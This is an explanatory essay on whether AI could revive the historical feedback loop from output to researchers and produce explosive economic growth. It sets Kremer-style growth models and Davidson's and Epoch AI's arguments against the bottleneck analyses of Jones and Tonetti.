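# Would AI revive the growth feedback loop from output to more researchers?

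## How population and ideas once sped up growth, and why that stopped

For most of history, economic growth sustained itself because more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. In rich countries, births fell as incomes rose in the late nineteenth century, so more output no longer led to more people. Some researchers argue that AI would restore the loop, because firms can use output to build more AI workers, and that growth would become explosive. Explosive growth means that gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, grows by more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. Other researchers argue that tasks only people can do would keep growth slow for decades.

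### The loop

Unlike other inputs to production, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but a spreadsheet program has to be written only once, as Jones (2022) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. If the world doubled its workers and machines but kept the same technology, it could copy every factory, staff the copies and make twice as much. If it also doubled its technology, each factory would produce more, and output would more than double.

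Economists call an input accumulable when its quantity rises as output rises. Machines are accumulable because firms buy more of them when output rises. If doubling all the accumulable inputs more than doubles output, the economy has increasing returns, and its growth can speed up. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives an example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output a year. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four inputs. Output quadruples, because doubling the first three inputs doubles it and doubling technology doubles it again. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from two to six. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36 units. Growth like this, in which the percentage rate keeps rising, is called super-exponential.

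The example assumes that research stays as productive as ever. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model that can do without that assumption. It begins with output on a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·L^a

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology and L is population. The exponent a lies between zero and one, so each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the last. Kremer takes a to be about two thirds.

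The next assumption, from Malthus, is that population grows when income per person is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below, so over long periods income per person stays constant. Income per person is Y/L, or A·L^(a−1). For this to stay constant, L must rise in proportion to A^(1/(1−a)). If a is two thirds, the exponent is three, so technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people at the same income per person.

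The last equation describes where technology comes from:

dA/dt = d·L^m·A^f

The left side is the technology added per year. On the right, d is how inventive the average person is. The exponent m gives the effect of population size. It is one if twice as many people have twice as many ideas, less than one if they duplicate each other's work, and more than one if contact between them helps. The exponent f gives the effect of what people already know. If f is one, a given population improves technology by the same percentage every year. If f is below one, there are diminishing returns to research, and each 1% improvement takes more effort than the last.

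Dividing the last equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, d·L^m·A^(f−1). Replacing L with its subsistence value makes that growth rate proportional to A raised to the power m/(1−a) − (1−f). Growth therefore accelerates when

m/(1−a) > 1−f

A 1% improvement in technology supports 1/(1−a) percent more people, who produce m/(1−a) percent more ideas. The same improvement raises the research needed for the next 1% by (1−f) percent. If the increase in ideas is larger than the increase in research needed, each 1% improvement takes less time than the last. Growth is then hyperbolic, meaning it would reach infinity at a finite date if nothing interrupted it.

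With m at one and a at two thirds, the condition holds for any value of 1−f below three, so growth can keep accelerating even if ideas get a good deal harder to find. Adding capital to the model raises this limit. If land's share of production is then only a tenth, a figure Kremer uses for illustration, the limit is ten.

### Evidence from history

Kremer first tested the model on estimates of world population going back to one million BCE. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. In his simplest case, where m and f are both one, the growth rate of population should be proportional to population itself. When he instead estimated the power to which population should be raised, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43. Any value above zero means that the growth rate rises as population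 rises.

Kremer's other test compares separate regions, so it does not depend on dating the growth of the whole world. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut five regions off from one another. Kremer assumed that all five began with similar technology and population density, so larger regions had more potential inventors. He then compared the regions in about 1500, just after Columbus reached the Americas.

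| Region | Land area (km²) | Population, c. 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four regions that stayed inhabited would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. With Flinders Island included, the chance is one in 120.

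Those odds are stronger evidence against luck than against other causes. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) notes that Eurasia also had more plants and animals suited to domestication. That alone might explain why its people farmed and Australia's did not. The model also fits the ranking better than the actual population densities. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted 0.06 people per square kilometre for the Americas, a sixth of the estimate in the table.

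*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) models output instead of population. It fits a single equation to gross world product (GWP) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the equation, the growth rate depends on GWP raised to a power B, with continual random shocks representing plagues, wars and lucky inventions. If B were zero, growth would be exponential, with a constant percentage rate on average. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the equation is run forward from 2019, GWP reaches infinity in a median year of 2047. Davidson used the same model to estimate a more useful date, the first year of explosive growth, and got a median of 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

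Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a forecast of infinite output, which physics forbids. When he added natural resources that production depletes to a related model, output collapsed instead of exploding.

### The case against a smooth acceleration

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, checked the sources and concluded that most of the premodern figures behind this account are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend and thinks a one-off transition fits at least as well.

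Kremer anticipated part of the complaint. He argued that random errors in the population figures should bias the results against his model. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. Roodman tested his result by scaling the oldest GWP figures up or down by a factor of nearly three, with smaller changes to later ones. The median date at which GWP becomes infinite in his model moved only to 2043 or 2050. Neither defence fully answers Garfinkel's point, because the data could still be too imprecise to distinguish a slow acceleration from a jump.

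Roodman's own diagnostics lend the critics some support. He refitted the model using only the data before each date and then simulated forward. Actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, and GWP in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Since 1960, actual GWP has been at low percentiles. A large step during the nineteenth century would produce this run of highs followed by a run of lows, whereas a smooth process with independent shocks should not.

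Commenting on Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use, but he disputed the conclusion. He argued that a model with separate constant growth rates for foraging, farming and industry has more numbers to adjust and fits badly after 1500, where the data are best and growth rose over centuries. Roodman, also replying to the essay, objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in strict proportion to output (B equal to one), even though any B above zero still leads to infinity. He also granted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that those episodes may all be over.

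The value of f poses a further difficulty. Garfinkel found that estimating a key parameter of Kremer's model from recent data may remove the hyperbolic growth. The arithmetic above shows how this could happen. On Jones's reading, modern US data put 1−f at about three, which is right at the limit for hyperbolic growth in the version without capital, though well within the limit for the version with capital. Davidson judges that the loop probably mattered a great deal but that structural changes around the Industrial Revolution mattered too, which seems about right. The regional comparison is evidence for the mechanism, but the ancient GWP series cannot support a forecast to the nearest decade.

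### Why the loop broke

In Kremer's full model, the acceleration could not last. Technology improves faster and faster, but birth rates have a ceiling, so population eventually cannot keep up and income per person rises above subsistence. Higher income at first leads to more surviving children. Beyond a certain level it leads to fewer, because better-paid parents lose more wages for each hour they spend on childcare, and because parents spend more on educating each child.

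In developed countries fertility has fallen since about 1880 even as incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. The rest of the world followed later. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, and births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. (In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had extrapolated the older trend to an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke.)

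People stopped being an accumulable input. More output still bought more machines and more research, but it no longer led to more people being born who could become researchers. This fits the timing of the change in growth of income per person in the leading economies, which stopped rising around 1900 and has stayed near 2% a year.

### Steady growth, and why it may fade

Growth stayed steady between 1875 and 1990 even though world population quadrupled. If more people simply meant faster progress, growth should have risen sharply. Jones explains this by keeping Kremer's equation for ideas and dropping the Malthusian one. L now stands for the number of researchers, which grows at a rate n that does not depend on output.

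The growth rate of technology is still d·L^m·A^(f−1). For it to stay constant, L^m has to rise exactly as fast as A^(1−f). The first grows at m·n and the second at (1−f) times the growth rate of technology, so

growth rate of technology = m·n/(1−f)

If technology grows faster than this, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the number of researchers, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, growth speeds up. Growth therefore settles at a steady rate, and a larger population makes people richer without making growth faster. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, because income per person can grow steadily only if the number of researchers does too. Only a limited share of people can do research, so in the long run the growth rate of researchers, n, cannot exceed that of the population.

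Roodman doubts that population can carry so much weight. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, and growth in income per person hardly changed. Part of Jones's reply is that ideas cross borders, so that a country's growth depends on researchers everywhere. The other part is a breakdown of the roughly 2% a year by which US income per person has grown since 1950:

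| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More researchers as a share of the population | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better matching of people and resources to jobs | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

Only the population term can keep adding to growth forever. Years of schooling cannot rise without limit, and in the United States they have levelled off since the 1990s. The share of people who work, or who do research, cannot exceed 100%. On this account, the past 70 years were unusually good for growth because several one-off gains came together and hid the effect of slower population growth.

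The breakdown is rough, as Jones says. He assumes that m/(1−f) is a third and that the labour force grows by 1% a year, and other values would give a different breakdown. On his figures, growth in income per person would fall from 2% a year to about 0.3% once the one-off gains end. Even in the United Nations' high projection, world population growth slows from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100, which would lower growth in income per person to about 0.2%. If the number of researchers stopped growing, technology would still improve, but its growth rate would fall towards zero.

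How soon growth would slow depends on f. Jones considers an economy growing at 2% whose long-run rate is 1%. Its growth falls to 1.5% in 14 years if 1−f is three, but takes 203 years if 1−f is 0.2, the value he gives for computer chips. Davidson puts the chance that population growth ultimately explains the modern era of steady growth at about 75%, which leaves a fair chance that the slowdown won't happen. Jones names two developments that could hold it off. The world could use research talent it has so far wasted, in China and India and among women. Machines could also do research in place of people, which would let the number of researchers grow even if the population did not.

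## The case that AI workers would restart the loop

If machines could do the work of people, firms could once again turn output into workers. Davidson bases his case for explosive growth on this point. He imagines Google announcing a robot that can do any human worker's task at lower cost. Total labour would be human labour plus robot labour, and firms could add to it by spending output on more robots. The robots would also do research, so the loop that ran before 1880 would start again, except that output would produce more robots instead of more people.

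Davidson reaches the same result by starting from machines. An economy that keeps adding laptops soon runs out of people to use them, so each new laptop adds less than the last. If AI could also do the job of the person at the keyboard, that shortage would disappear and further investment would keep paying off. Economists can get this result from the models they already use for modern growth by changing one assumption, about how well capital can replace labour.

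### Would harder ideas stop the loop?

Research has become much less productive over the past century, which might cancel the gain from extra workers. Kremer's acceleration condition offers a way to check. With machines in place of people, output is

Y = A·K^a

K is the stock of machines and a is the share of income that goes to their owners. Human labour and land are fixed, so the equation leaves them out. If firms reinvest a steady share of output, the stock of machines ends up rising in proportion to output, much as population once did, so the condition carries over. Dividing both sides by m gives

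1/(1−a) > (1−f)/m

The left side is now the percentage by which a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output, and with it research spending. For the right side, Davidson uses an estimate from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), based on about 80 years of US data. By that estimate, research effort has to rise by about 3.1% for every 1% improvement in technology.

| Economy | Machines' share of income (a) | Extra output from 1% better technology | Extra research required |
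|---|---|---|---|
| People and machines, as today | 0.33 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Break-even point | 0.68 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Machines do all the work, land earns 5% | 0.95 | 20% | 3.1% |

Today the loop returns only about half of what it needs, and even that estimate is generous because it assumes that money can buy unlimited researchers. In an economy where machines do all the work, the loop returns more than six times what is needed to offset ideas getting harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) derive the same break-even point of 0.68 in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. This means that land and other inputs that nobody can make more of would have to earn almost a third of all income for the loop to fail.

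Natural resources now earn less than 5% of income, according to Trammell and Korinek's survey of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025). If machines cannot make up for scarce resources, that share will rise as machines multiply, and growth will eventually slow. Trammell and Korinek think that slowdown is a long way off, partly because people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the ground.

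Davidson found that, in a range of models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had kept rising with output. This suggests that falling births, rather than ideas becoming harder to find, ended the historical acceleration, though he says the cause remains uncertain.

### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek consider what happens if AI takes over production but not research. In the simplest case people and machines are interchangeable:

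Y = A·K + B·L

Here A is the productivity of a machine and B is the productivity of a worker. Machines build more machines, so output grows exponentially even if no new technology raises A. If A rises, the growth rate rises too, so the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next. Workers' share of income falls towards zero.

Investment can drive growth by itself even if machines are imperfect replacements for workers, as long as the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is currently no higher than one, so a shortage of workers limits what extra machines can add. Above one, enough machines can make up for any shortage of workers.

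With land in the model, growth no longer speeds up forever if technology improves at a constant rate. It settles at 1/(1−a) times that rate, where a is machines' share of income. If technology improves by 1.3% a year and machines' share is a third, as it is now, output per person grows by about 2% a year. If their share is 95%, output grows by about 26% a year, even though AI has contributed nothing to research.

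How soon an economy could approach such a rate depends on the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cost from the computing power of the human brain. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second and AI software is equally efficient, one worker's worth of computing costs about $15,000 at 2023 prices. An economy that invested 20% of its output, an ordinary rate for a Western country, could then grow by 30% a year with no technological progress.

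That estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. If machines lose 30% of their value each year, the economy has to invest 40% of its output, which some East Asian countries have done. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each. But the price of a given amount of computing was halving about every two and a half years.

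Expensive robots might delay the change without preventing it. Trammell and Korinek describe a robot that can do everything a worker can but never gets cheaper. As technology improves, wages rise and the robot's price does not, so eventually it is worth building. In their model this happens once

capital per worker > price of a robot × a/(1−a)

If a is one third, the right-hand side is half the robot's price. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the United States has $70 trillion of capital and 180 million workers, or about $390,000 of capital per worker. By these figures, a robot that could fully replace an average worker and lasted as long as other equipment would already be worth building at any price below about $780,000, but nobody yet knows how to make one.

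### How likely is explosive growth?

Davidson puts the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives this century above 30%, and the chance that it then brings explosive growth above one in three. Multiplying these lower bounds gives an overall chance of more than 10%. Elsewhere in his report, he puts the overall chance at about 30%.

Davidson wrote in June 2021, and his first number is now more out of date than his second. Trammell and Korinek cite a median forecast from the prediction platform Metaculus that AI will match people at any intellectual task by 2033, though this excludes physical work. If AI that can replace workers now looks close to certain this century, Davidson's reasoning gives an overall chance of at least one in three.

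Davidson gives lower odds than the table above might seem to justify because growth models leave out many things that could slow a real economy, such as regulation, the time physical experiments take and tasks AI cannot do. He thinks it more likely than not that none of these would keep growth below 30%, but says he has spent little time on the question.

He is less impressed by the objection that no country has ever sustained growth above about 10% a year. In 1750 the same reasoning would have ruled out 3% growth, because the world economy had never grown faster than 0.3%. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the historical range as a ceiling, but it gives no reason to expect another tenfold increase. The case for that depends on the models.

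Erdil and Besiroglu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, give three reasons to expect explosive growth. Two have already come up, namely increasing returns once output can buy labour and the speed at which firms could add cheap AI workers. The third is a one-off jump in output as AI takes over existing tasks. If AI does 90% of tasks very cheaply, people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, output rises about a hundredfold. If that took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year over that period, even if it later returned to normal. But the hundredfold figure assumes practically unlimited AI labour, and they estimated that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million brain-sized workers.

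They then rate nine objections by the chance that each would block explosive growth:

| Chance of blocking it | Objections |
|---|---|
| 10–33% | Regulation; scarce inputs such as land and energy; slow automation; AI systems that do not reliably do what people intend; official statistics that miss the growth |
| 1–10% | Research that proves harder than expected; a preference for human-made goods and services; the failure of earlier inventions to speed up growth; physical limits |

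One advantage for regulators is that training advanced AI takes large, visible computing facilities. Erdil and Besiroglu expect this advantage to fade as better software and chips make training cheaper. They also doubt that governments would cooperate for decades while giving up so much wealth and military power. They cite Britain, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery from the 1780s to the 1840s and failed to stop either. This is only one case, and a data centre is harder to hide than a smuggled spinning machine.

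On scarce inputs, they calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land nearly a hundredfold before reaching the Earth's limits. But buildings and equipment might take too long to put in place for growth to be explosive. China, the best precedent, grew about 10% a year for decades and 15% in its best years, while explosive growth requires 30%.

Slow automation could matter more, because if output rose ten-thousandfold over 80 years, growth would average only about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that 30 to 40 years is about the longest the transition could plausibly take. They add that the last tasks to be automated would be the most valuable, because each would be holding back everything else, so most of the growth would come in a burst at the end. Both replies assume that AI eventually takes over nearly all tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that growth might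 never become explosive if unreliable AI left a quarter of tasks to people and tasks were very hard to substitute for one another.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all tasks, which on their scale means 33% to 66%. They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. Their ratings alone could support a lower estimate, because if the five objections in the top row were independent, the chance that at least one held would be between 41% and 87%. They argue that the objections are not independent, since AI good enough to get around one obstacle would probably get around others too. That seems right, but it makes their conclusion depend heavily on a judgement about how useful very large numbers of AI workers would be.

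### What if AI takes over research first?

AI may be able to do research before it can do most physical work, but automating research alone might not change long-run growth much. If production still needs people, a 1% improvement in technology yields only about 1% to 1.5% more output to spend on AI researchers. Because ideas get harder to find, keeping technology growing at the same rate would take 3% more. In one version of Trammell and Korinek's model, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of population growth to a half. If population grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

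The first few years could be very different. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Their combined computing power had been doubling about every ten months. Even a temporary burst of research on this scale might produce the robots that production needs, and the faster growth would then last.

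Some fields also give much better returns than the economy as a whole. For each 1% increase in research effort, technology in general improves by about 0.3%, computer chips by about 5%, and AI software by what appears to be more than 1%. The software estimate is based on the computing needed for a given AI capability, which has roughly halved each year, meaning that efficiency has grown a little faster than the number of AI researchers. If AI did all the software research, better software would let the same chips run more AI workers, who would improve the software again.

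In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine such effects in one model. Research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every field. In the model, growth becomes explosive when these two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

A simplified example shows how two weak loops can add up. Suppose AI does all research but people are still essential to production. A 1% increase in research effort improves general technology by about 0.32%. This raises output, and the number of AI researchers that firms can afford, by one and a half times as much, or about 0.5%. Because this is less than the original 1%, the loop fades out. Now suppose the same 1% increase also improves AI software by 0.6%, which is also too little by itself. Together, the two loops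 add about 1.1% to effective research effort, more than the original increase, so growth accelerates.

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and within six years the model reaches a singularity, the date at which growth becomes infinite. The simulation takes this level of automation as given, so it cannot show when, or whether, AI will reach it. It also assumes that returns to research match recent trends in AI progress. With so little automation elsewhere, most of the acceleration presumably has to come from software. The estimate of returns to software research is only slightly above the break-even value of 1%, and it ignores help from other fields and inputs other than researchers. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

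Trammell and Korinek raise two further doubts about growth from research alone. AI researchers may need new information from the real economy, such as records of how people do their jobs, which would accumulate only as fast as the economy grew. Faster research could also discourage investment, because each invention would earn profits for a shorter time before a better one replaced it.

### Can research run in parallel?

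All these estimates of research returns come from a period when the number of researchers grew fairly slowly. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the estimates may not hold if that number suddenly explodes. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, with each round depending on the results of the one before.

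AI research has similar limits. Extra chips allow more experiments at once, but some computations in each experiment have to wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and build on each other's results. They should be better at this than people, since they can share code and experiment records immediately, and Trammell expects a large one-time gain when they take over the research. After that, progress would depend on how quickly better tools allowed more researchers to work usefully at the same time.

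If that capacity grows at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual models still hold. If it grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology, an explosion still happens, but later. If it grows just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

Nobody has measured which of these is closest to the truth. Trammell, now head of economics at Epoch AI, suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when the extra agents stop helping. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He mainly doubts forecasts of its timing, which would include the six-year simulation.

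The limit matters much less for production. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that make the same discovery add only one idea. If machines did all the work and land earned 5% of income, output growth could still approach about 26% a year with technology improving no faster than 1.3% a year.

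## The case that tasks left to people would hold growth back

Output can grow by 26% a year only if machines do all the work. If some essential tasks still need people, those tasks can limit the whole economy, however productive the machines become. Economists call such tasks bottlenecks or weak links.

### Why slow work comes to dominate

A hairdresser serves about as many customers a day as a century ago, while a clothing worker makes far more shirts. Suppose half of a town's workers make clothes, the other half cut hair, and people always want the two in the same proportion. If clothing workers become twice as productive, some of them can move to hairdressing, and the town gets a third more of both. The next doubling adds only a fifth. Even if making clothes took no workers, output would only be twice what it was at the start, because everyone would already be cutting hair.

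Salons also have to pay about as well as factories or lose their staff. Haircuts therefore get more expensive while clothes get cheaper, and a growing share of spending goes to the work that improves slowest. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. As the slow sector's share of spending rises, the whole economy's growth slows towards that sector's rate.

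*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, applied this idea to AI. (Charles Jones also developed the semi-endogenous account of steady growth.) In their model, making goods and finding ideas both require many tasks, and machines take over more of them over time. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, the slowest tasks limit how fast the economy can grow. But in the same paper, growth can reach infinity at a finite date if machines take over every task in both production and research. So the dispute is about whether machines will ever do the last tasks, how soon, and how fast the economy can grow until then.

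### What infinite productivity would be worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work through an extreme case. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. If e is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises by the factor

(1/(1−s))^(e/(1−e))

This follows from how their model combines tasks. Leaving out the weights on different tasks, total output is

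Y = (Y₁^(−r) + Y₂^(−r) + …)^(−1/r), where r = (1−e)/e

The power −r is negative, so a plentiful task adds almost nothing to the sum, and scarce tasks make up most of it. Each task's fraction of the sum equals its share of costs. If a task with cost share s becomes infinitely productive, its part falls to zero, leaving 1−s of the original sum. Raising 1−s to the power −1/r gives the formula.

| Share made infinitely productive | e = 0.2 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.75 |
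|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the size of the software industry) | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (half of what the economy pays workers) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited free software would make the United States about 2% richer if e is one half. Charles Jones uses a similar calculation in an essay for the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He finds that AI could replace half of all economic inputs and raise output by only 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the journal's managing editor. The 19% matches the table's figure for an elasticity of 0.2.

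These gains are small partly because the formula assumes that displaced workers stay idle. In the town, all the extra output came from clothing workers who became hairdressers. If every input that AI replaced could move to the remaining tasks, the exponent would be 1/(1−e) instead of e/(1−e). Automating half the economy at an elasticity of 0.2 would then multiply output by 2.4 instead of 1.19. The larger exponent also explains the hundredfold gain that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated for automating 90% of tasks at an elasticity of one half. If nobody changed jobs, the gain would be tenfold. The actual gain probably lies between these two cases, since an accountant can retrain as a nurse but an office building is of little use for nursing.

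### How easily tasks replace one another

Jones and Tonetti infer e indirectly, from estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. They cite a review with a mean estimate of 0.3 and newer studies with values between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for e because firms automate more tasks when labour becomes scarce, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

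They also look at what happened when computing became cheap. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If the tasks computers do could easily replace other tasks, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on computers. Instead, the share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. This is good evidence that e is below one, but it does little to establish whether e is 0.2 or 0.7, and the table shows how much depends on which it is.

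*Comment on Barnett 2025* describes a different method, which Barnett proposed. He used the sudden shift to working from home during the pandemic to estimate how well remote and in-person work replace each other, and put the elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and 10. If AI made the remote workforce a thousand times larger, output would rise about 300-fold at the top of that range and between 1.5-fold and threefold at the bottom. But the pandemic mainly showed that people can do the same task in another place, not that extra office work can make up for a shortage of electricians.

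### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the past. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and then asked how far firms had automated each task at intervals of about a decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over roughly 2% of the tasks that people still did.

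Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official data on output, wages and profits. They assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs.

They then estimated that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) would have disappeared. On this account, most growth came from automating new tasks, because the work that people still did soon limited the gains from better machines on the old tasks.

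Much of this depends on ChatGPT's estimates of the rate of automation. If the true rate was half the estimate, the gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the estimation a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

### Explosive growth, but slowly

Their model of the future includes the loop from output to research, and improving machines gradually take over more tasks in both research and production. As in the previous section's models, growth can explode without a growing population only if 1% more research spending eventually adds more than 1% to output.

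The results for a future that continues past trends changed noticeably within three months, as a comparison of the January and March versions shows:

| | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Output above its earlier trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% |
| Eventual extra output from 1% more research spending | 1.40% | 0.95% |
| Long-run growth if the tasks left to people dwindle but never quite vanish | Explodes, with infinite output after about 178 years | Rises very slowly towards 19% a year |

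The January version also has output only 4% above trend by 2040. In the March version, growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. In both versions, whether machines will eventually do the last tasks makes almost no difference over the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything, but eventually falls to about 0.5% a year if 3% of tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their own tasks at that same 0.5% rate, which they chose by introspection.

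The March version adds a scenario in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In this scenario, 1% more research spending eventually adds about 2% to output. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In his May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones calls this scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. His newer figures are higher, with growth of 13% a year by 2040.

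A model designed to show how bottlenecks slow growth can still produce explosive growth before 2060, because growth that rises to infinity must first pass 30% a year. Jones and Tonetti regard this scenario as an extreme. In the March version, growth also starts too high, at 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

Charles Jones's essay relies more on history. Electricity, engines, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived during 150 years in which US income per person grew by about 2% a year. He suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI might do no more than that for a while. New technology also spreads slowly. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race organised by the US military in 2005.

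Even within one job, automating a task may leave plenty for people to do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than radiologists. As Charles Jones notes, there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their work.

Even so, he thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

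Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes only once the last weak links are automated. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect a late burst of growth if automation is slow. The two pairs differ mainly over how long the wait would be. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the transition can be slow only if AI that can do everything needs far more computing power and data than the AI that first speeds up growth. The steady growth of 2% a year in Jones and Tonetti's data suggests a long wait.

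### Bottlenecks inside research

AI might remove the bottlenecks in production sooner if it made research fast enough, but research has slow tasks of its own. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory with a fixed budget and many tasks. The laboratory's progress depends on how many of the tasks AI can do, how productive AI is at them, and how easily one task can replace another.

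He sets the elasticity at one half in most of his examples, based on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields that found roughly that value for the median field. But that study compared the people on research teams, and machines might combine with people differently.

Machines, buildings and materials take up about a third of research spending. If all of them became infinitely productive, the laboratory would spend its whole budget on the remaining tasks and progress would speed up by a factor of

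(1/(1−1/3))^2 = 2.25

The exponent is two because money can move between tasks, as workers did in the town example. If AI could improve only half of these inputs, because the rest are things like telescopes and electricity, the factor would be 1.44. Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks that researchers now do.

| Researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
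| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

These upper limits assume that AI and all other research machines become infinitely productive. A tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI does slightly more than half of researchers' tasks, however capable it is. Once AI does 80% of those tasks, machines about ten times as productive as today's would be enough for a tenfold speed-up.

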